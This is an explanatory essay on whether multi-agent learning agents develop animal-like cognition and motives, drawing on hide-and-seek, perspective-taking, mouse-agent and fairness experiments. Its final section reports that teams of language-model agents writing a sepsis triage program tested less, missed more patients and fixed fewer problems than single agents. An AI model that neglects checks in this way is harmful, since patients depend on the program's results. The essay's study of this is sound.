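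Language models offer a quicker way to create agents that can deal with one another by name. In *TerraLingua* (2026), food is scarce, and agents can give energy to a named neighbour, steal it or spend it on a child. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control the agents. Each agent uses two units of energy to move, one to stay still and 150 to reproduce, and dies when it runs out. These worlds have several of the features that standard training lacks. But the models were already trained on human writing about hunger, families and theft, so an agent that shares food with a friend may not have learned to do so from scarcity in the simulation.

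## Did the agents develop animal-like cognition?

The hide-and-seek agents began with random networks, so whatever they knew about boxes, walls and opponents must have come from playing. Their forts suggest that they knew quite a lot, but an agent could build a fort using either a habit that works only in that game or more general knowledge, such as object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight.

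### Five tests for the hide-and-seek agents

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker and colleagues gave agents trained on hide-and-seek five new tasks with the same actions and kinds of objects. They trained the agents on each task and measured how quickly and how well the agents learned it. For comparison, they gave the same training to agents with randomly initialized networks and to agents that had previously explored the arena for a curiosity reward.

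| Test | What the agent had to do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide left or right behind a wall, then predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curious agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box in an arena with six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting place | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order that it had to discover | Slightly better than both |
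| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final score as agents with random networks, but slightly slower to reach it |

The last result is the most surprising, because the hiders had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games. If they had learned that a closed ring of boxes protects whatever is inside it, they should have had a large advantage when they had to protect a cylinder. Instead, agents with no prior training learned the task slightly sooner. The hiders' skill was probably tied to the circumstances of the game, where they built shelters around themselves, often with teammates and against existing walls.

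Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were "entangled", which made them hard to separate through further training. On tasks where the agents did better than the others, they may have reused general-purpose features of their networks, such as a good way of encoding where things are, rather than whole skills, though this is conjecture. The test also made learned skills rather hard to use. Before each task, the researchers replaced the network's final layer with random weights, so the agent had to relearn how to turn its internal activity into actions. An agent could therefore be slow to learn a task even if it already had a good understanding of the objects involved.

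The object-counting test avoids this difficulty because the researchers froze the agent's network and trained only a new output that read its memory. The test therefore measured whether the memory already contained information about the hidden boxes. It evidently contained some, but no more than a curious agent's memory did.

The researchers also tested agents from each of the six stages of hide-and-seek. Memory for places improved as training went on, and agents from the last stage did 20% better at lock and return than agents from the first. In the two building tasks, agents from the first stage did about as well as the others, although they had not yet learned to use tools. Agents from the first stage were also the best at counting objects and did much better than all the comparison agents, but they lost this ability with further training.

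That loss is easier to explain if training keeps only the skills that the current contest rewards than if the agents had acquired object permanence as a general concept, which would have been useful at every stage. While the teams are running and chasing, each has to keep track of opponents that disappear behind walls. Once the hiders spend most of the game in a fort, this tracking may matter less, and training may use that part of the network for something else.

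Without further training, the agents could handle slightly more hiders, boxes or ramps than they had trained with, so their skills were more flexible than a memorised routine. But the five tests give little evidence that the later stages taught them general ideas about objects or construction. The steady improvement in memory is the best evidence that the autocurriculum built a broader ability.

### Knowing what a rival can see

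Hide-and-seek depends on what others can see, so it might teach an agent to take another's point of view. This ability, called perspective taking, is part of theory of mind, the capacity to infer what others see, want or believe. A hider that stays behind a wall may represent what the seeker sees, or it may have learned only that certain positions lead to a better score.

Researchers have studied perspective taking in chimpanzees by making them compete for food. A dominant chimpanzee nearly always gets food that both it and a subordinate can reach. In an experiment by Hare and colleagues (2000), two chimpanzees faced each other from separate cages with food between them, and in one condition a piece of food was visible only to the subordinate. The subordinate got more food in that condition, which suggests that it took account of what its rival could see. Aru and Vicente (2018) point out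 in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* that such a contest is easy to give to artificial agents, because getting food is a clear goal to reward.

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a simple grid version of the food contest between a dominant and a subordinate. The subordinate earns 1,000 points for taking food the dominant cannot see, loses 1,000 for taking food the dominant can see, and loses 0.1 for every step. The dominant sees everything in front of it. To decide whether to approach the food, the subordinate has to take into account where the food is, where the dominant is, and which way the dominant is facing.

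After 20 million steps, the best agents took the food 93% of the time when the dominant could not see it, and left it alone 99% of the time when the dominant could. These agents observed the world from their own position and moved relative to the direction they faced. The worst of the four designs took the food only 33% of the time when the dominant could not see it.

The researchers had expected a map-like view to help, since it shows where the dominant and the food are relative to each other. It did help when a network only had to judge whether the food was visible. A network with a map passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training, while one with the agent's own view reached only about 83% after twenty. But a map makes movement harder to learn. An agent with its own view can follow a simple rule such as "go forward if the food is ahead", while an agent with a map must first work out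 which way it is facing.

Passing this test does not require any idea of seeing. There are no obstacles, so if the dominant faces east, it sees the food whenever the food is further east than it is. If *x* is the east-west position, the rule is to stay away when

*x*(food) − *x*(dominant) > 0.

The other three directions need the same subtraction with the sign reversed or with north-south positions. If the dominant were replaced by a lamp that spoiled any food in its beam, the agent would face exactly the same problem and could solve it with the same network, even though a lamp can't see.

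Psychologists distinguish level 1 perspective taking, which is understanding what another individual sees, from level 2, which also includes understanding how it looks to them. Labash and colleagues call their agents' ability "level 0" because the agents needed thousands of games of the same task to learn it, whereas children and chimpanzees pass level 1 tests without training on them. The dominant was also a fixed part of the environment that never moved or learned, so the experiment shows what agents can learn from a reward but not what an arms race between rivals would add.

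A simple decoder could predict whether the dominant saw the food from the network activity of three of the four kinds of agent. This shows that the networks computed the relevant fact instead of memorising more than 20,000 starting positions. But they may not have represented it as a fact about another mind, because a decoder would find the same signal in an agent that was avoiding the lamp.

### The case for shortcuts

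Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) make this objection to the field as a whole in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that many deep learning results that look like theory of mind can be explained by shortcuts, simple cues that happen to give the right answer in a particular task. Narrow tasks make such shortcuts easy to find. They recommend studying agents in more complex, open-ended environments and focusing mainly on the inside of the network.

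The argument is persuasive for the grid experiment, where the shortcut fits in one line. It is less conclusive as a contrast with animals, which may use shortcuts too, as Byrne's account of animal deception suggests. A chimpanzee might also avoid food that a rival is facing because it has lost such contests before. The important difference is that the chimpanzees applied whatever they had learned in ordinary life to an unfamiliar test. An agent that used a shortcut that flexibly would be more animal-like than one with a perfect score on the task it trained for.

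Researchers have also tried to train networks directly to model other agents. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network to observe many kinds of agents and predict what a new one would do after seeing only a little of its behaviour. The network passed some standard tests of theory of mind. But as Labash and colleagues note, it learned from correct answers supplied by the researchers, observed the whole environment, and did not act in it. The result shows that a network can learn to model other agents when it is trained to predict them, but not that it would develop such models because it had to compete with them.

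Ordinary training has done less well in broader tests. *SocialAI* (2021) introduced a set of simple worlds for testing the social skills of reinforcement learning agents, and concluded that the agents would need better architectures, possibly including ways to model other minds. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning did not give small language models a theory of mind that carried over to other tests. Larger models may do better, but they could have learned this from human writing rather than from competition.

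### Learning from experts

Many animals save effort by watching others that know what to do. Artificial agents do not seem to learn to do this just by being around others. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed learners among experts and found that ordinary reinforcement learning agents mostly failed to make use of them. The learners began to do so when the researchers also trained them to predict what they would observe next, in environments where following an expert was worthwhile. They could then take cues from experts in new environments too.

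In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which the agents could discover by following an expert. During training, the expert sometimes disappeared partway through a game, so the agents had to remember the route. They learned to imitate new demonstrators, including humans, within a single game, although they had not trained on human data.

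This is more like animal social learning than anything in hide-and-seek, because the agent learns a new route by watching, without millions more games of training. However, the ability depended on a training programme that made experts useful, made them disappear and encouraged the agents to notice them, which means the designers supplied much of the agents' reason to watch.

### Shared activity in mice and agents

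Two recent experiments from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) compare agents with animals directly, by recording activity inside both. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) let pairs of unfamiliar mice sniff, chase, fight or ignore each other for 20 minutes. Miniature microscopes recorded 9,006 excitatory and 3,331 inhibitory neurons in a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps regulate social behaviour.

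They then looked for patterns of activity that the two brains shared. If *X* is the activity of one mouse's neurons over time and *Y* the other's, the method finds sets of weights *a* and *b*, of fixed overall size, that make

cov(*Xa*, *Yb*)

as large as possible. In other words, it looks for a weighted sum of one mouse's neurons that rises and falls with a weighted sum of the other's. Each such pair is a shared dimension, and the method goes on to find a second, a third and so on. Some matches will arise by chance, so the researchers shifted one recording in time by 10,000 random amounts and kept only dimensions that were stronger than at least 97.5% of the shifted versions.

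About 30% of the variation in the activity of inhibitory neurons was shared between the two mice, compared with about 5% for excitatory neurons. When a solid divider separated the mice, the researchers found no significant shared dimensions. Coordinated movement made up only 9% of the variation in the mice's behaviour, so they did not share activity just because they were moving in the same way. The shared activity also reflected what the partner did independently.

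Zhang and colleagues also trained two artificial agents with separate networks for 80 million steps. An explorer earned reward for visiting new tiles, and a chaser earned it for colliding with the explorer. The explorer's reward rose steeply at first, then fell as the chaser improved, so the training included a small arms race. The trained agents had shared dimensions too. As a control, the researchers trained other pairs that earned nothing for collisions and could not see each other. These pairs had almost no shared dimensions, even when later given a view of the whole arena, so seeing the same scene could not explain the result. Shared activity also appeared in three other simulated environments.

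The researchers ran an experiment on the agents that would be very difficult in mice. Just before the chaser chose each action, they removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from its activity. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed further away. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen activity had no significant effect.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that shared activity is a fundamental property of interacting neural systems, though they acknowledge that the agents lack much of real animals' behavior. The conclusion may well be right, but such a general property is weak evidence that the agents resemble mice in particular. Two machines on a straight track could each have one artificial neuron whose activity equals the distance between them, with the chaser moving to reduce that distance and the explorer moving to increase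 it. Their neurons would rise and fall together, so the analysis would find a shared dimension. Setting the chaser's neuron to zero would stop the chase, and the shared dimension would disappear if neither machine had a reason to track the other.

These machines would reproduce the main results from the agents, including the control and the removal experiment, without anything worth calling social cognition. A chaser cannot catch a moving target unless its internal state depends on where the target is, so much of the similarity follows from the task. The mouse results are less predictable, because nobody rewarded the mice for paying attention to each other and the task did not require the two types of neuron to differ so much. The agents have no counterpart to those two types.

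The chaser's network represented its partner's behaviour more strongly than the explorer's did, and the mice that did more of the chasing also represented their partners more strongly. But a pursuer generally needs to watch its target closely, while the explorer also has to look for new tiles, so the roles could produce this difference.

### A task that takes two

In the second experiment, mice and agents faced nearly the same problem. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained 38 pairs of thirsty mice in neighbouring compartments. To get water, both mice had to poke their noses into a port at almost the same time. Over 30 daily sessions, the researchers shortened the permitted gap from 3 seconds to 0.75.

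Two mice that poke often will sometimes coincide by luck. To estimate how often, the researchers kept one mouse's pokes in place and shuffled segments of the other's record 1,000 times. By the end, 76% of the pairs did better than this chance level. Three controls helped to show that the mice were responding to each other:

- An opaque divider replaced the transparent one, and coordination dropped.
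- When each mouse earned water for its own pokes, the pairs coordinated no more than chance would predict.
- When only the second mouse needed a partner, it also failed to coordinate above chance, although it could have earned water by copying the first.

The last result suggests that success depended on both animals adjusting to each other.

The researchers trained ten pairs of agents on a grid with a barrier down the middle. An agent's reward was

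4 × (correct trials) − 0.5 × (misses) − 0.1 × (steps),

where a correct trial required both agents to poke within two steps of each other. The ports moved after each success, so a memorised route was not enough. The table shows how the two versions compared.

| | Mice | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the partner | Sight, smell and touch through a perforated divider | The partner's exact coordinates |
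| Behaviour that grew with training | Approaching the partner's side, waiting, and poking noses towards each other | Waiting |
| Without information about the partner | Coordination near chance | Few correct trials; agents trained this way never learned to cooperate |
| Interference with the network | Silencing neurons across a brain region | Switching off selected artificial neurons |

The researchers recorded from the mice's anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in social decisions. The activity of many neurons there varied with the partner's position, and 76% fewer neurons showed this pattern when the divider was opaque. Silencing the region for one second before a poke reduced success, but silencing it afterwards did not affect the following trials.

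The researchers identified the agents' "hold" neurons, which were active when an agent was near its port and its partner was far away, and "proceed" neurons, which were active when both were near. Switching off the proceed neurons reduced pokes by 73%. Switching off the hold neurons barely changed the number of pokes but increased misses, because the agents no longer waited. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

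Weizhe Hong, the study's senior author, says in UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* that the parallels suggest "fundamental computational principles" common to biological and artificial intelligence. The reward formula may explain the waiting more simply. If an agent is at its port and its partner is five steps away, it loses 0.5 points by poking at once, but only 0.3 points by waiting three steps, after which it can earn 4. Any learner that knows where its partner is and maximises this reward should learn to wait, whether or not its cognition resembles a mouse's.

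A network that succeeds at the task must have some activity that depends on both agents' distances from their ports, because the correct decision depends on both. Jiang and colleagues defined hold and proceed neurons by how well they followed these distances, so it is unsurprising that switching them off impaired performance. The finding that different neurons supported holding and proceeding is more informative, because a network could have solved the task using the same neurons for both.

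The differences between the mice and the agents also seem to depend on the task. The mice often poked their noses towards each other just before acting, and their movements became more synchronised immediately afterwards. As they gained experience, they did this at an angle that let them turn quickly to the port. The agents had no use for such signals because they always knew each other's exact position, and the researchers did not expect any. If agents with only a brief or blurred view of each other developed a similar way of preparing together, that would be a more interesting parallel than waiting.

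*Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation that includes the same nose-poke task, makes a more useful comparison by testing principles from mouse brains in artificial agents. Mouse brains appeared to process information about the self and the partner separately, and to represent the partner's position relative to the animal's own. The agents built on both principles had two attention mechanisms that could focus on different parts of the scene. One came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings. These agents coped significantly better with new social situations than agents with a single mechanism or a standard image-processing network. This is evidence that the brain's approach has practical advantages, but the designers had to build part of that approach into the agents.

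### Tests that could tell the difference

Researchers could adapt the food contest to test whether an agent has animal-like cognition or only behaves like an animal. The agent would first learn in an open arena to avoid food in front of the dominant, and then meet the following situations for the first time.

| New situation | An agent that only checks which way the dominant faces | An agent that represents what the dominant sees and knows |
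|---|---|---|
| A solid screen hides the food from the dominant | Avoids the food | Takes it |
| A glass screen stands in the same place | Avoids the food | Avoids it |
| The dominant watches someone place the food, then turns away | Takes the food | Hesitates, because the dominant knows where it is |
| The dominant wears a visor that the agent has tried on and found opaque | Avoids the food | Takes it |

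The first attempt matters most, because with enough practice an agent could learn a separate rule for each row. The glass screen is there to test whether the agent treats all screens as safe. Success with the visor is the hardest to explain as a habit, because the agent has never seen how anyone else behaves when wearing one. It would have to apply its own experience of not seeing to another individual.

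Looking inside the network would help decide between the remaining explanations. Researchers could use a decoder to find the signal for "the dominant sees the food", then reverse it to check whether the agent chooses differently. A stronger test would be to look for the same signal in a different game. If the network used it to choose a hiding place in hide-and-seek and a meal in the food contest, the signal would be much closer to a general idea of seeing than one that exists in only one task.

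The mouse comparisons need to be tested against rival explanations. Researchers could compare the recordings from mice with several programs that solve the same task, including a simple hand-written one, to see whether the trained agents match the mice any better. They could also use the agents to predict something unknown about mice. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex reduced the number of correct trials but did not significantly change the number of pokes or misses, which matches neither of the results from the agents. But that experiment silenced many kinds of neurons. If silencing only the hold neurons in mice increased misses without reducing pokes, the agents would have correctly predicted how a mouse brain divides the task among its neurons, a division that the rules of the task do not determine.

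## Did the agents develop animal-like motives?

The mice in the nose-poke experiment worked for water because they were thirsty, while the agents that learned the same task had only a formula that rewarded correct trials. An agent's behaviour can serve the reward its designers chose without reflecting a motive. A motive here means something the agent keeps seeking, by new means if necessary, when that reward no longer supports it.

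In the 1950s, the American psychologist Harry Harlow raised infant rhesus monkeys with two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and the other covered in soft cloth. The infants spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother even when only the wire one gave milk, so they had not learned the preference from being fed. An agent with an equivalent motive would seek out a companion that had never helped it to score.

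### Habits and goals

Persistence alone does not show a motive, because habits persist too. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behavior by devaluing the outcome. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or giving it a drug that makes it ill after eating. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. If it presses less from the start, it had been pressing to get that food. If it presses as much as before, pressing has become a habit, which often happens after long training.

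Many reinforcement learning agents would behave like the rat with the habit. Suppose an agent stores a value Q for pressing the lever and updates it after each press:

Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q),

where r is the reward. Once Q has reached 1, making the food worthless changes nothing until the agent presses again, and Q then takes 22 presses to fall below 0.1. If researchers have frozen the agent's network, Q never falls. An agent that predicts the result of each action before choosing could stop at once, provided it knew that the food had lost its value.

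### Rewards that selection would favour

Evolution gave animals hunger, thirst and curiosity, which usually lead to behaviour that helps them survive and reproduce. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) looked for the rewards that would give a learning agent the highest fitness, and found that the best ones did not simply copy fitness.

In one simulation, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Every step on which it was not hungry added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 sets of rewards, and the best was:

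| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the important difference is in the top row, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every set of rewards that beat the best eating-only set included a penalty for thirst. Larger penalties worked less well, and agents that were rewarded too much for quenching their thirst did not eat often enough.

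In a second simulation, the food was in boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat immediately or the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared during the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best rewards penalized a hungry agent less when one box was half open (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). Agents with these rewards learned to open boxes while there was nothing to eat, so they could feed as soon as food appeared.

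Opening empty boxes looks like curiosity, and for half a lifetime it does nothing for fitness, but the agent still receives an internal reward for it. Similarly, people enjoy artificially sweetened drinks because sweetness is rewarding even without the sugar that made a taste for it useful. Animals' motives can therefore also be understood as internal rewards that sometimes occur without the benefits for which selection favoured them.

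Singh and colleagues chose rewards for their agents by testing every option on a list, and each agent lived alone. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) and the later study of fear in prey, agents instead inherit their parents' rewards with small changes.

In hide-and-seek and most other self-play, the designers fix the reward. Competition changes how the agents earn that reward but cannot give them a new one. It could produce something like a drive only if the rewards could change too.

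### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) let competition adjust the rewards on a large scale. They trained 30 agents at DeepMind to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. In training, two players on each team defended a base with a flag. A player scored by carrying the opponents' flag home while its own team's flag was safe. Tagging an opponent sent it back to its base and made it drop any flag it was carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes won.

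The agents received only screen pixels and their game points, and the maps varied from game to game. Each agent took 4,500 actions per game, so the final win or loss gave little indication of which actions had mattered, and agents trained only on that result learned nothing.

The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward for 13 kinds of event. Apart from a discount for later events, an agent's internal reward for a game is the sum of wₖnₖ, where wₖ is the weight of event k and nₖ is the number of times it happens. Suppose the weights are 2 for picking up the flag, 5 for capturing it and −1 for being tagged while carrying it. An agent that picks up the flag three times, captures it once and is tagged twice while carrying it gets 6 + 5 − 2 = 9, whichever team wins.

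In an inner process, each agent learned to increase its own internal reward. At the same time, in an outer process, the program periodically compared pairs of agents by their estimated chance of winning. It replaced the weaker agent's network and weights with copies of the better one's, then raised or lowered some of the copied weights by 20%. Similarly, natural selection acts on reproductive success, while the animal learns from pleasure and pain.

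At first the agents had a high reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Over about 450,000 games, this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the opponents capture a flag doubled. Four increases of 20% are enough to double a weight, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.1. The agents learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Towards the end, as the penalty for opponents' captures grew, they defended their own base more.

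The agents became better than strong human players on maps that were new to both. A pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. After six hours of practice, two professional game testers learned to beat the agents consistently on one fixed map by studying and avoiding the agents' usual routes. When the maps changed from game to game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

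The evolved rewards seem to have contributed to this skill. In a test without opponents, pairs of agents fetched as many flags as they could. Agents trained in a population with Quake's standard points fetched 14 per match. Agents with evolved rewards but otherwise the same set-up fetched 23, and the full version, which also processed the game on two timescales, fetched 37. But Quake's standard scoring awards no points for seven of the 13 events, whereas the evolved rewards started with a weight for every event. Some of the improvement from 14 to 23 may therefore have come from rewarding more events rather than from selection.

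### Did Capture the Flag produce drives?

Jaderberg and colleagues chose the 13 events and decided in advance whether each would be a reward or a penalty. Multiplying a weight by 0.8 or 1.2 never changes its sign, so selection could make the penalty for being tagged larger or smaller but could not turn it into a reward. No event corresponded to companionship, revenge or status, so selection could not produce a drive for any of them.

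Inheritance also worked differently than it does in animals. A weaker agent copied a stronger agent's trained network along with its rewards, whereas an infant monkey inherits drives from its mother but not her skills. Because the altered rewards always went to an experienced player, they may have worked more like a training schedule than drives that guide an animal from birth.

Midway through training, the agents often followed their teammates around the map, but they had mostly stopped by the end. Their internal reward did not depend on being near a teammate, so the behaviour lasted only while it helped them get other rewards. This suggests that following was a useful tactic rather than a sign of a lasting motive for company.

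*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a survey in which the agents were rated as more collaborative than the human participants. They may well have been better partners, but the game rewarded collaboration. Teammates won or lost together, and the designers had given a positive weight to a teammate's successes. An agent could therefore be an excellent partner without any attachment to the other player.

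The researchers did not run a devaluation test. They could have put an agent in a small room with the flag beside it, penalised it for touching the flag, and then returned it to its own base in an ordinary game. If the agent immediately stopped crossing the map to fetch the flag, the flag had been its goal. If it ran the usual route anyway, the route was probably a habit.

### Aggression, overuse and rank

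Other agents have behaved in ways that would suggest strong motives in animals. In Gathering, where two agents collect apples and can fire at each other, the agents fired more when apples were scarce. In Wolfpack, they hunted together more when the designers raised the reward for a joint capture or let a wolf share in a capture from further away. Leibo and colleagues explain the larger reward by saying that two wolves can better protect a carcass from scavengers, but the game contains no scavengers, so the agents' only advantage is the larger reward itself.

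Similarly, firing in Gathering requires no anger, since removing a competitor is worth more when apples are scarce. The resemblance to animals still shows that scarcity can make conflict worthwhile for a very simple learner. But an angry animal may keep fighting after the food is gone, and the basic result gives no reason to expect the agents to do so, except from habit.

A dominance order could also arise without any desire for rank. Suppose two agents repeatedly compete for food that gives a reward of 4, and each fight reduces both agents' rewards by 1. If the stronger agent wins 90% of fights, its average gain from fighting is 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, while the weaker one's is 0.1 × 4 − 1 = −0.6. The weaker agent learns to give way, and the fights stop. In a larger group whose members can recognise each other, the same learning could produce a pecking order. To show a motive for status, researchers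 would have to find an agent that gave up reward to rise in the order when a higher rank brought no more food.

Agents also overuse shared resources. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) placed groups of five agents in two games about collecting apples. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a group that picks everything soon has nothing left. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the field to clean polluted water, which earns that agent no reward. Ordinary agents stripped the Harvest field as fast as they could and collected about 400 apples between them. In Cleanup, they ended up with none. In a 2017 study of a similar shared resource by Pérolat and colleagues, self-interested learners also failed to reach the best outcome for the group.

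The agents received a reward of 1 for each apple they collected and nothing for the apples they left to grow. This reward alone can explain their greed, but any restraint would be harder to explain.

### Building in fairness, or evolving it

For the two games, Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave their agents inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. An agent loses reward when it earns more or less than the others. For example, if an agent has earned 10 and its partner 4, and the penalty is half the difference, the agent's total falls to 10 − 3 = 7. The penalty can make it worthwhile to leave apples for the others. This is closer to a social motive than anything in Gathering, because the agent gives up apples for it, but the designers built it in and searched for the strength that worked best.

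Wang and colleagues tried to evolve such a motive instead. They added to each agent's reward the output of a small network, which received a running total of what every player had recently earned. Past earnings faded by 2.5% a step, so an apple counted for half as much after about 27 steps. Selection acted on the reward networks while the agents learned to play. In Capture the Flag, mutation multiplied parameters by random factors, but here it added random amounts to them. Another player's success could therefore turn from a penalty into a reward.

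The outcome depended on who played together and on how selection judged the reward networks.

| Reward network | Choice of players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperators play with cooperators | No better than ordinary agents |
| One for each agent | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One for each agent | Cooperators play with cooperators | Very high group reward |
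| One shared by all five players | Random | As high as with the hand-built inequity aversion |

When each agent had its own reward network and met others at random, selection mostly favoured selfishness. An agent whose network made it clean the water would help four others earn apples while earning fewer itself. Matching cooperators with one another solved the problem, but only because the program could measure how cooperative each agent had been. With a shared network, selection depended on the whole group's total earnings, so letting one player exploit the rest did not improve a network's score.

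The evolved networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was apparently enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding in themselves. Harvest seemed to require something more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to stop one another from picking too many apples.

These results are good evidence that selection can produce something like concern for others, and that rivalry between individuals is not enough to produce it. But the researchers built much of this result into the experiment. They chose the group's total reward as the measure of success and told every agent exactly how much reward the others had received, whereas an animal has to judge how well another is doing from its behaviour.

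Wang and colleagues compare a shared reward network to a cultural norm that spreads when groups that follow it do well. A norm seems a better comparison than a gene, because the agents kept separate policies and could be paired with a different reward network in the next game.

### Preferring one's own group

The reward explains the agents' behaviour in Harvest and Cleanup. But *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) reports a social preference that the reward did not favour.

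The researchers trained eight red agents and eight blue ones. The agents collected coloured resources and then chose a partner to interact with, and both earned more if they had collected similar resources. The agents' own colour did not affect what they earned. In some games all the players were the same colour, while others mixed the two groups in varying proportions. From time to time, the researchers took a copy of an agent, turned off its learning, and let it choose between a motionless red agent and a motionless blue one.

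Agents of both colours preferred their own colour. The preference was strongest in groups that never met the other colour, and weaker in groups that had more contact with it. Whenever there was some contact, the preference also faded over time. It remained very strong even when the groups could see each other but were kept apart by a wall. It disappeared when the layout gave agents almost nobody but the other colour to interact with.

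An agent could favour its own colour at first without disliking strangers, because it meets its own colour more often. Suppose every meeting earns a reward of 1, and the agent's estimate of each colour's value starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 at each meeting with that colour. After 20 meetings with its own colour and two with the other, the estimates are 0.88 and 0.19, so the agent favours its own. After 200 meetings with its own colour and 20 with the other, they are almost 1 and 0.88, and the difference has shrunk.

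In another experiment, one member of each group was a worse partner because meeting it took more time. When the extra time was moderate, agents were better at picking out and avoiding the worse partner in their own group than the one in the other group. Training runs with a larger difference also tended to produce a stronger preference for the agents' own colour. An agent with too little experience of the other group to tell its members apart may avoid all of them because of one bad partner.

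Testing an agent whose learning has been switched off, on a choice that colour should not affect, shows about half of what a devaluation test would. It shows that the preference exists without any reward for it, but not that the agent is pursuing company of its own colour as a goal. Since the preference fades once the agent has learned enough about the other group, it looks more like a gap in knowledge than a motive. Köster and colleagues use the result to argue that human group bias need not come from an inborn drive, though they accept that such a drive may also exist. Similar behaviour in humans and agents therefore may not mean that the agents have acquired a human motive, and in some cases the behaviour may not require that motive in humans either.

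### Fish that follow one another

McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, raised artificial fish with no outside task in virtual tanks modelled on those in two zebrafish experiments. The only reward was for curiosity, which the researchers calculated in four different ways, and every version of the fish gradually learned to swim close to other fish.

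Real zebrafish develop in much the same way. According to a simple rule from the earlier research, if a fish has N₁ companions on one side and N₂ on the other, the chance that it turns towards the first side is

p × N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p)/2,

where p is the share of time it spends responding to others. In the real fish, p rose from 0.01 at six days old to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. An adult with two companions on one side and one on the other should therefore turn towards the two about 59% of the time. By the end of training, all four kinds of artificial fish had reached at least the adult value.

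The artificial fish did not fully match the behaviour of real zebrafish. When all the companions were on one side, the artificial fish were more likely to turn towards three than towards one, while the number made no difference to the real zebrafish. The artificial fish also tended to swim in front of or behind one another, probably because each had a single forward-facing eye.

McGraw and colleagues suggest that the artificial fish seek company because other fish are the least predictable things in the tank. If so, the artificial fish have a kind of motive, but they seek surprise rather than companionship. A ball moving at random or a screen showing unpredictable pictures might attract them just as well. Real zebrafish might seek company for different reasons, even if their movements fit the same formula.

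The researchers then raised blue and orange fish separately, stopped all learning, and let each fish choose between a familiar colour and a new one. Most of the artificial fish spent nearly all their time with the familiar colour, compared with about 62% for the real fish in the original study. Fish raised alone showed little or no preference, and fish whose curiosity reward was a thousand times weaker showed less preference than the others.

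It is odd that curiosity led the fish to prefer familiar colours, since a colour they had never seen ought to be more surprising. An active curiosity reward might well have drawn them towards the strangers, but they could not respond to it because their networks were frozen. McGraw and colleagues compare the freezing to the sensitive periods in which some young animals form lasting preferences, and they expect this kind of learning to produce social behaviour only if such a period exists. They may be right that early habits can become lasting social preferences, but in these fish the researchers made the habit permanent by switching off learning. If they had switched it on again, the preference might have faded or even reversed.

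### Do teams of language models have human failings?

Two 2026 studies report problems in teams of language models that resemble those in human workplaces. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

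With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. It also depended on the task, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, when recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

On the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed fewer of the missed patients, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. On average across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points, so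 these behaviours accounted for 84% of it. The link was weaker in the news task.

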